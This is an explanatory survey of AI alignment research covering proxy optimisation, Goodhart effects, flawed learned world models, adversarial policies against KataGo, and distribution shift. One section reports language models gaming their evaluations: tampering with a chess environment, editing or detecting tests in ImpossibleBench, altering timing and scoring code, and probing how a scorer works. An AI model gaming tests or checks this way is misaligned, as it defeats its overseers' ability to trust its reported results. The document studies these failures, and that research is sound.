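Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Suppose the law requires the hospital to spend at least 1 unit on training. The agent then stops at a 99 to 1 split, with a true value of 4.60. A hospital that had been spending only 5 units on each good, with a value of 3.22, would be better off, even though it could have had 7.82.

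Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level. We could rescale ln x + ln y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks any two budgets. The agent would make the same bad choice, but the theorem would no longer apply. Neth instead starts from the best attainable states. If these keep some omitted attributes above their minimum, an agent that drives every omitted attribute to its minimum must miss the best result. This seems a better account of what goes wrong, because it predicts regret in a wide range of cases without requiring that things end up worse than they started.

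A score that includes everything people care about can still fail if it weighs those things wrongly. In one example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals it serves and customers' satisfaction, but some weightings lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

At least in the two-good example, getting the weights somewhat wrong does much less harm than leaving a good out. If the agent maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y, it chooses 60 and 40, and true value falls only from 7.82 to 7.78. The weights would have to be 0.99 and 0.01 to reproduce the 99 to 1 split.

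Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This brings back the frame problem, because the agent needs to know what it has to leave alone. The other is to let people revise the proxy as the world changes. In the two-good example, someone would tell the agent to stop at the even split. This can guarantee improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and doesn't interfere with their revisions. (An agent could also treat the score as evidence about what people want instead of as the final word.)

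Designers could also limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small amount of information about what people want can be enough for a useful proxy, as long as the agent stays close enough to a harmless starting policy. But the hospital can find the best stopping point in the table only by looking at the true value, which it couldn't write down.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

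*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* describes an example of one of them from 1902, when French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every dead rat and some residents began breeding rats.

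| Effect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors in the score | The best of fifty suppliers last month was partly lucky and does worse this month |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur in conditions where the usual link to the goal no longer holds | Above its design limit, a wind gauge reads too low and stops tracking storm damage |
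| Causal | Intervening on the score, or on something connected to it, breaks the link | A teacher raises pupils' marks, but they have learned nothing more |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the score | Hanoi residents breed rats to collect the reward |

The two-good example is extremal, because anyone who had seen only medicine budgets below 50 would have found that more medicine always went with more value.

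Regressional effects happen with every imperfect proxy, but their only result may be that high-scoring options turn out less valuable than their scores. Suppose each score is the sum of an option's true value and an error, and the two are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

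The outlook is worse if very large errors are more common than very good options. The top scores then come mostly from errors, so pushing the score higher achieves nothing. It does harm if large errors tend to accompany bad outcomes. Maier and colleagues draw this conclusion from recent mathematical results, which cover only certain families of probability distributions. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, partly because nobody can measure how the errors are distributed. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case likely. Their other reason is stronger. A proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so large errors can grow in many directions.

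### Whether understanding what people mean is enough

Most of these arguments predate language models that can explain why nobody should rescue a woman by blowing up her house. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that such models should change our view of how hard alignment is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier writers thought alignment was hard partly because nobody could specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people can.
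2. GPT-4 can make such judgements about as well as an ordinary person, at least in everyday cases.
3. Developers can ask it for these judgements and use them, so in practice they have such a function.
4. Part of the problem has therefore turned out to be easier than those writers expected.

Barnett didn't claim that this solved alignment, or that earlier writers had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. The third premise separates his argument from the simpler observation that models understand a lot.

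Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a very capable system to understand human values, and had thought the hard part would be getting it to care about them. Bensinger had written an essay in 2013 called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes explaining that it was about how complex a system's goals would have to be, not about limits on what the system could predict.

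Part of this dispute is about who predicted what, but it matters more whether a model's judgement can now stand in for a complete specification. In ordinary cases it often can. If a hospital asks a good language model to keep the antidote in stock, nobody needs to add a clause about neighbouring hospitals. The model supplies many of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to supply, which greatly reduces the work of foreseeing cases.

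A model's judgement is less dependable when it is the target of strong optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* illustrates this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Of the four settings, people prefer the one that sends both trains straight on, tolerate the two that slow one train down, and want to avoid the one that makes the trains crash. An agent that agrees with people exactly about the first three but gives the crash the highest score would choose the crash every time. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and giving just one bad setting the highest score would still make the agent choose it.

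Like the argument from complexity, this rules out a guarantee without showing that disaster is likely. For disaster to follow, the judge would have to mistakenly rate a terrible outcome above all others, which would be surprising for a model trained on a lot of text about trains. But Barnett's second premise is about everyday cases. A strong optimiser searches for high scores, so it may find the cases that the judge wrongly rates highly.

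Yudkowsky and Bensinger's reply raises the separate question of whether a model that can identify what people want will pursue it when something else earns a higher score. Researchers can test this on current models.

### Models that exploit tests they understand

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In an early case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Nothing in its training taught it what a race is for, so its behaviour shows only that the score was incomplete.

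Similar behavior is harder to excuse in recent language models. Maier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers told models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win by legal play, they often tampered with the game's environment to register a win. This is suggestive, but "win" is a loose instruction, and a model might take it to permit any method.

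Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini created ImpossibleBench (2025) by altering the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. Leading models often did this, but the rate depended on the wording of the prompt and on whether they had access to the tests.

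The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In 2025 it found o3 tampering with the code that timed or scored its work. METR later asked the model ten times whether its approach had followed the user's intentions, and all ten answers were no. These answers show that the model had the knowledge needed to distinguish its approach from what the user intended. They don't prove that it was representing those intentions while it worked, since the question may have prompted it to do so.

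Newer models still have this problem. In June 2026, METR estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, so the result depends mainly on the rule for cheating. In August 2026, METR reported on a group of OpenAI agents that seemed to be trying mainly to find out how an evaluation's scorer worked.

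These cases show that representing an intention and acting on it are different achievements. A model represents the user's intention if it can use information about that intention, for example to answer questions about it or to predict what the user would object to. It acts on the intention if it does what the user wants even when something else scores better. Training on human writing encourages the first. Training that rewards passing tests can weaken the second, because it reinforces whatever passes, and a model that understands a test well is better placed to find its flaws. (The effects of such training can also spread beyond the tests.)

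Changing the wording of the prompt affected how often models cheated in ImpossibleBench, so what a model represents about the user's wishes can still influence what it does. But this influence is unreliable, and explaining the instruction can't fully repair a fault in how the model uses what it already knows. Developers also have to fix the tests or change what they reward.

This limits what Barnett's argument can establish. Language models have made it much easier to get a judgement about what people want, so a hospital can now leave many things out of its instructions. But if the developers trained the ordering system on the share of requests filled, that score may still determine what it orders. Asking the system to explain why patients need the antidote would not reveal whether it does. The hospital would learn more by testing what the system orders when ordering the antidote lowers the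 score.

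## How learned world models are tested, and where they break

Lowering the ordering system's score for buying antidote would show whether the system acts on its picture of the hospital. Researchers also need to test whether that picture is accurate, because an agent with exactly the right goal can still do harm if its picture is wrong. They run most of these tests on networks that learn street directions, planetary orbits or board games, where they know the true state and rules and can check the network against both.

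### Four defects of a representation

A representation is *partial* if it leaves out something that matters, *false* if it implies something untrue, and *inconsistent* if its parts contradict each other. It can also be *brittle*, as when a new pack size makes an ordering system order the wrong quantities.

| Defect | In the ordering system | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | It has no expiry dates, so fresh and expired vials look the same | Present situations that differ only in what may be missing |
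| False | It has twelve vials on record, but the shelf holds four | Compare what it implies with the facts |
| Brittle | It handles single vials correctly and packs of five wrongly | Change the task in a way that wouldn't trouble a person |
| Inconsistent | It forecasts six days of stock, and also that the antidote will run out tomorrow | Reach the same situation by different routes |

We can state all four more exactly. Let s be a sequence of events and q(s) the state it leads to. W(q(s)) is the set of continuations, of any length, that the world allows from that state, and M(s) is the set that the model treats as possible. A perfect model satisfies

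M(s) = W(q(s)) for every possible s.

A partial model gives M(s₁) = M(s₂) for two sequences that lead to states with different futures. An inconsistent model gives M(s₁) ≠ M(s₂) for two sequences that lead to the same state. A false model allows something impossible in the world or rules out something possible, as when it represents a live computer network as a simulation. A brittle model is correct for familiar sequences but wrong for unfamiliar ones that a person would find no harder.

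The defects overlap, since a model that gives two answers about one state must be wrong at least once, but it helps to separate them because they need different repairs. The ordering system can't learn about expiry dates until someone records them, whereas its two stock forecasts may already contain all the information it needs. Every useful model leaves out most of the world, which is harmless when the omitted details never affect what happens next. A model could have none of the four defects and still divide the world into categories that people wouldn't recognise.

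### What next-step accuracy hides

Developers usually train these networks to predict the next item in a sequence, so the obvious test is how often they predict correctly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a model has completely recovered a world with finitely many states and fixed rules if it gets the set of possible next steps exactly right in every state. A model that gets these sets nearly right may still have recovered very little of the world's structure.

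"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect-4 to show that a model can score almost perfectly on making legal moves while containing no information about the board. The grid has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players drop discs until it is full. A model that picks columns at random, with no memory of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because the columns are hardly ever full.

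Trained networks can take similar shortcuts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. They then trained the networks a little further to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but even the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks seem to have kept a partial representation of the board, with roughly what they needed to predict the next move.

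High accuracy can hide the other defects too. Test cases usually come from the same source as the training data, so they rarely include the change that would expose a brittle representation. A false rule may give the same answers as the true one across the whole range tested. And a network can treat two routes to the same junction differently without losing accuracy, as long as it correctly predicts the usual next turn after each.

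### A taxi network without a street map

The taxi experiment in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* shows how much a model's accuracy and understanding can differ. The researchers generated turn-by-turn directions between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, and another from random walks through the streets.

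Both networks did very well by the usual measures. The next turn they predicted was legal almost every time. A *probe*, a simple model trained to read a fact from a network's internal activations, recovered the current intersection in over 90% of cases. For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, the shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then sampled pairs of routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same turns are possible from there however the taxi arrived, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. In another test, they created detours by giving each of the network's turns a fixed chance of being replaced with a random legal turn.

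| Training data | Pairs of routes treated alike | Valid journeys, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The fall to 69% seems to mean that the network failed nearly every time something pushed it off its route. The shortest-route training journeys average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of journeys that long (0.99³⁸) would have no detour.

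The comparison of routes is less clear-cut. The researchers counted a turn as acceptable if the network gave it more than a 1% chance, so a small difference in probability near that threshold can look like a different map. The detour results don't depend on the threshold, though, and they support the same conclusion.

The random-walk network was the better of the two and coped well with detours, but when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted its journeys, the map contained false streets. Some ran in impossible directions, and others would have had to pass over other streets. Random errors wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's real layout.

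### Planets in the right place and forces that are wrong

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. For a planet of mass m₁ at distance r from a sun of mass m₂, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Kepler's description is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit. Newton's also covers a rocket, or a planet that something has knocked off course.

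Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network learns Newton's law of gravity from orbits alone. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). They then trained it further to output forces, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs on each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

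A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the task was feasible. But the five formulas needn't mean that the network learned five laws of gravity. A formula-fitting program always returns a formula, and if the network's force predictions are poor, that formula may only be fitting their errors. The safer conclusion is that learning to predict positions did little to help the network predict forces.

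The researchers ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that can all recite Newton's law. Each model received an orbit of 450 points, with the force given at ten of them, and had to supply the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the law in the data as well as apply it.

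*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the original failure to how the network received its data. The earlier team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. A probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The coordinates were represented too inaccurately for any network to calculate distances well from them.

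Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks positions as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training, and varied how many past positions each network received. A network given only the last two positions had something like Newton's model, since a probe could read the force from it almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network given the last 100 had something like Kepler's model. The R² for force was about 0.9, but a probe could now read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

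The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, so training on prediction didn't push it to represent the force in addition to the ellipse. Its model works for a single undisturbed planet but leaves out the force, which would be needed to predict the orbit if a new body came past. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their evidence is that a probe can find the force inside that network, but this doesn't establish that the network uses it.

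### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Chess can be used to test whether a network has learned the rules and whether it uses the information a probe can find in it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to predict chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. They built adversaries to play White against the networks. The strongest adversary picks the legal move after which the network gives some illegal reply the highest probability. A single illegal reply proves that the network hasn't fully learned the rules, so the test needs no threshold.

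None of the networks passed. The networks trained on ten million random games made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games, but the strongest adversary forced them into an illegal move in 97% to 99% of its games.

A network that learned from 16 million human games looked much sounder, and the same attack succeeded only about 39% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was staying close to positions that people usually reach. When they opened games with random legal moves instead, the attack succeeded in 67% of games after 20 such moves and 86% after 60. The network was brittle, because the rules are the same in unfamiliar positions. Many of the networks also broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

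Some of the failures occurred without an adversary. When White played the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability, the network trained on human games made an illegal reply in 29% of games. Rare errors add up over a long game, so a player whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time has an 18% chance of making at least one illegal move in 100.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the networks' activations. If a network chose its moves using the board that the probe reads, an illegal move should result from an error in that board and be legal on it. They checked this on the illegal moves that one of their attacks produced. For the network trained on human games, only 19% were legal on the probe's board. In the other 81%, the activations contained information that ruled the move out, but the network made it anyway.

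Earlier studies of Othello networks had argued that the board state a probe reads does influence the next move, so networks may differ in whether they use it. A probe alone can't show whether a particular network does. Even if developers find an accurate picture of the world inside a model, the model may be choosing its actions on some other basis.

### From one step to many

An agent that plans has to predict many steps ahead, and each prediction builds on the last, so small errors might cancel out or grow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Word to World* by training a language model to imitate text-based environments. Agents carried out tasks inside the imitation, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. They compared the success rate of the replays with the agents' success rate when working in the real environment from the start.

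| Environment | Next state exactly right | Replay success, relative to direct success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 67% |

These results are good evidence that small errors don't always ruin long predictions. The imitation held up well in the three environments with a limited set of objects and rules. In WebShop, where a search can return almost anything, about a third of the success disappeared. Single-step accuracy alone would have ranked WebShop above TextWorld, but TextWorld's low single-step score is partly an artefact, because different wordings can describe the same state.

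The averages also don't show how the imitation's errors affect planning. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker agents, succeeded at every TextWorld task inside the imitation, but only 69% of those runs worked when replayed in the real environment. Some of its plans had succeeded because the imitation was wrong. An agent that searches for a plan that works in its model will sometimes find one that works only there, just as choosing the option with the highest score favors options whose scores are too high by luck.

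More recent models have trouble keeping track of a simulated world even when its state is written down for them. Chen and colleagues also gave models a story and asked them to update a simulated world to match it. In one example, a courier brings a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate. The benchmark scores separately whether each required event happened and whether the events were correctly related by cause, order and timing. GLM 5.3 Flash completed 75% of the required events but only 57% of the relations, and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored 74% and 58%. All eight models in the study did worst on cause. A model could leave the gate open, as the story requires, without the guard ever receiving the card, and checking only the gate would not reveal the error.

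The models did worst when they had to predict what would happen under a proposed plan. Three of them scored between 0.14 and 0.16 out of 1. The scoring is strict, since a prediction counts only if it identifies both which detail of the world changes and its exact new value.

### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

The same kind of defect has also turned up outside small networks and artificial tasks, in KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo has the rules built in, but it had to learn which moves are promising and who is likely to win from a given position. It learned this mainly by playing against itself.

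*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained another program purely to beat KataGo. The adversary plays rather badly by normal standards. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

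Even when KataGo had time to search ten million positions for each move, the adversary could still win. The strategy is also simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, an experienced player who would normally have no chance against such programs, used it to beat several of them without a computer's help.

A person can see that a ring of stones is running out of empty points about as easily as they can with any other group. But rings rarely matter in games between good players, so self-play had done little to train KataGo to judge them correctly. Its judgement of positions was therefore brittle, and its great strength in ordinary games did not reveal this. KataGo tries to win, as its developers want, and it sees the whole board, so neither its goal nor its senses explain the failure.

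KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One adversary used no ring and instead got KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This adversary won 91% of games against the 2023 network when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but it was less effective when KataGo searched more. A human expert could also reproduce the new attacks.

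The same researchers tried two further defences (repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network), but newly trained adversaries beat both. The tests end with the May 2024 network, so they don't show whether later KataGo networks would resist such attacks. The results are still discouraging, because the developers had advantages that a hospital would not offer: Go has fixed rules and complete information, they knew what the attack looked like, and they could generate as many practice games as their computing power allowed.

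### Whether competence requires a sound world model

These cases suggest that a system can be very good at its task without an accurate model of the world. Two theorems give conditions under which a system must have an accurate model to perform that well.

The earlier theorem concerns *causal models*, which specify what affects what and can therefore predict the results of an intervention. In the ordering system, a causal model would include the fact that an empty shelf lowers the dispensing figures. A model based only on correlations may treat those low figures as a lack of demand.

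Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent can be robust to a wide class of shifts only if it has learned an approximate causal model. They assume that:

- the agent's decision affects its score, but none of the other things that the score depends on;
- no single policy is best under every shift;
- the shifts include every way of fixing or distorting individual variables, as well as mixtures of these, and the agent can adapt its policy to each shift;
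- the agent has low regret under all of them.

The agent's decisions then determine a causal model of everything that affects its score, except in a vanishingly small set of special cases. The model is exact when regret is zero and approximate when regret is small, with errors that shrink as regret falls.

The assumption about the agent's decision excludes most of the agents discussed so far, because their decisions change their environment. For example, ordering antidote changes the stock. Richens, Abel and colleagues dropped this assumption in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025). They assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals that take several steps, an observer can work out from its choices how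 likely each action is to lead to each state.

To illustrate the method, suppose a supplier delivers each order on time with a probability of 70%. Before placing 100 orders, the agent must choose one of two goals: that at most k arrive on time, or that more than k do. If k is 69, "at most" has a 45% chance of success and "more than" has 55%. If k is 70, the chances are 54% and 46%. An agent whose chance of success is always at least 90% of the best available must therefore choose "more than" at 69 and "at most" at 70. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 70%, without looking inside the agent.

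With only one order, the choice would show just that on-time delivery is more likely than not, so the theorem needs goals with many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimizing only for immediate results need not have learned the probabilities at all.

Both theorems imply that if an agent's behaviour doesn't determine a good model of its environment, the agent must fail under some shift or at some goal in the relevant class. The shortest-route taxi network doesn't exactly match the formal conditions, but it fits the pattern because it has no coherent street map and can't cope with detours.

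Neither theorem implies that a system that performs well on average has a sound world model. The taxi network found 97% of the shortest routes, and KataGo beats every human who plays it normally. But the theorems assume low regret under *every* shift, or competence at *every* goal in a large class, and good average performance on familiar cases is weak evidence for either assumption. Showing that a real system meets either one would probably be as hard as checking its world model directly.

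The theorems may also guarantee less of a model than people hope for. In the 2024 theorem, the model covers only what affects the agent's score, so it can leave out the neighbouring hospital if that hospital doesn't affect the score. An observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour, but it need not exist in readable form anywhere in the network. Both theorems assume a list of variables or states fixed in advance, so they don't cover open-ended environments.

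### Whether scale repairs the defects

An optimist can accept all of this and still expect the defects to disappear as models grow. The argument is that shortcuts work on narrow data but need more and more exceptions as the data become more varied. Eventually the true rules become the simplest way to predict everything, and a large enough network will find them.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the chess experiments, networks trained on more games were reliably harder to attack. Li and colleagues found that their imitations improved predictably with more data and larger models. Failures found in older models may also not hold for a 2026 model. For example, in 2024 Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every one of their seating puzzles, but allowed the same continuations after equivalent sets of clues only about a fifth of the time.

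The taxi experiment suggests that the optimist's argument depends more on variety than on size. Another network was trained on near-shortest routes, with about ten times as many journeys as the shortest-route network and about 17 times as many parameters. It treated only 5% of route pairs alike, compared with 10% for the smaller network, and performed no better on detours. The random-walk network had the same number of parameters as this larger one and did far better. It was trained on three times as many journeys, but those journeys also showed what happens when a taxi leaves the sensible route. Orbits are a harder case for the optimist, because the network with the longer memory predicted better but represented the force less well.

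Another option is to change the training task. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several steps ahead at once, so that the networks would represent different routes to the same future similarly. This helped but created a new fault. In a toy world, the only two paths were A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, the network strengthened a step from A to D that never occurs.

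Zhong and colleagues therefore added a penalty that ties the network's internal predictions to the states that follow. They compared the network's internal states after different histories that shared the same next position and destination. On small street-like maps, the similarity between these states rose from 0.22 to 0.38, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They also report better resistance to disturbances on the Manhattan data. This is progress, but the networks still represent the same situation differently depending on the history that led to it.

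The best evidence on current models is the world-running benchmark from September 2026, in which every model did worst on cause and effect. Scores also fell as the researchers provided less structure and the models had to build more of the world themselves. Three of the models tested are labeled "Flash", which usually marks the smaller and faster model in a family, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better than those three. Even so, the defects haven't disappeared from recent models in general.

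Scale does seem to make errors rarer in ordinary use, and that is enough for many purposes, because a rare error does little damage on average if the cases that expose it turn up only by chance. Rarity protects much less when something is searching for those cases. The chess and Go adversaries searched for mistakes and found them in networks that hardly ever made one in normal play. A planning agent also searches, though nobody built it to attack its own model. The more purchasing plans the ordering system compares, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because its model is wrong.

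## Distribution shift, including the shift an agent causes itself

When the ordering system searches through many purchasing plans, the one it picks may be unlike any in the hospital's records. This is a distribution shift that the system itself causes. Most of the theory deals with external shifts, such as new patients or new rules, and assumes that the learner has no influence over them.

### Three kinds of shift

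A distribution shift is a change in P(x, y), the frequency with which each pair of input x and right answer y occurs. For example, x could be a patient's record and y the correct diagnosis. Researchers sort shifts by what stays the same.

In an *input shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. A painted chair is still a chair, so a rule that captured what chairs look like would still work, but the network may have learned a rule that works only for photographs.

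In a *label shift*, some answers become more or less common, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. Suppose 90% of patients with flu have a fever, and so do 10% of patients without flu. When 1% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has an 8% chance of having flu. In an epidemic where 20% have flu, the chance is 69%. A system trained when 1% of patients had flu would still predict during the epidemic that a patient with a fever probably doesn't have flu.

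In a *concept shift*, the relation between the input and the right answer changes. If a regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug, the correct prescription for the same patient record changes. This is the hardest kind of shift for a model to adapt to, because the old examples it learns from now have the wrong answers.

### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do after a shift. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

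error in use ≤ error in training + ½d + λ.

The first term is the classifier's error rate on the training distribution. The second, ½d, measures the divergence between training and use. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules the learner could have chosen, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. The last term, λ, is the total error across training and use of the best shared predictor, the single rule for which that total is lowest.

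The proof starts from the fact that, in use, the learned rule can be wrong only where the best shared predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most ½d more often than in training, and in training they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The learned rule's error in use is therefore at most the sum of its training error, ½d, and λ, the shared predictor's combined error in training and use. With a training error of 2%, a ½d of 5% and a λ of 3%, the error in use can't exceed 10%.

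A developer can learn only the first of these numbers from the training data. Estimating the divergence also requires inputs from the setting where people will use the system, but not the correct answers for those inputs. One method is to train a second classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The more accurate it is, the larger the divergence. A hospital could do this after a few weeks of operation, but not beforehand.

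Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new setting, which the developer lacks. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the term "nonestimable". Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, which is reasonable when people would apply the same rule in both settings. A concept shift can make λ large without changing the inputs.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong when developers work only on the terms they can measure. A popular technique trains a network to represent both sets of inputs the same way, which brings the divergence close to zero. In the paper's counterexample, training inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½. Inputs in use lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and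 1½" is correct for every input in both sets, so λ is zero.

If the network now adds 1 to the negative numbers and subtracts 1 from the positive ones, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence disappears. But "yes" now means the upper half in training and the lower half in use, so any rule that is perfect in training is wrong every time in use. λ has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, although it still holds.

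### Models that tests can't tell apart

That counterexample is contrived, but a related problem occurs in practice. Developers usually test a model on *held-out data*, which are examples from the training distribution that were not used in training. A training process is *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on such data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that these models often behave very differently from one another after a shift.

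One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Growth of 0.2 a day fits an illness that lasts one day, with β = 1.2, and one that lasts ten days, with β = 0.3. In the standard model of epidemics, the share of people infected at the peak is

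1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

This gives a peak of 1.5% of the population for the short illness and 30% for the long one. Both models fit the early data perfectly, so which one the learner returns depends on arbitrary details, such as its starting guess for D.

Large networks have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the parameters. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images hardly predicted its score on pixelated ones. A larger network trained on far more images averaged 55.5% on pixelated images, but its copies' accuracy also varied several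 times more on those than on ordinary images.

The researchers found similar variation in networks that detect eye disease when they tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that this happens because training measures error only on the training distribution, which does not determine how a network performs on other data.

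Some failures under shift have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so more data of the same kind would only have strengthened the network's reliance on it. Retraining with a new seed is a good test for underspecification, because the copies' predictions will differ after a shift. But the test would miss the reliance on ink, since every copy would probably learn to use it.

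D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model on inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, also tries building clinicians' expectations into the model. Both approaches can distinguish between models that perform equally well on held-out data, but only if someone has thought of the relevant difference.

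### How optimisation moves an agent into its own errors

An agent's actions help determine which situations it encounters. A recommender system, for example, can change its users' preferences through what it shows them, so its training data gradually stop matching those preferences. Researchers call this *auto-induced distribution shift*.

Optimisation can cause a shift even if the world doesn't change. Suppose the hospital asks pharmacists to rate a large sample of ordering plans, trains a network to predict their ratings, and has an agent choose the plan with the highest predicted rating. The network predicts the ratings accurately for every plan except one, which marks undelivered orders as received.

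| Plan | Share of training data | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plans | 98.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best plan | 1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad plan | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 |

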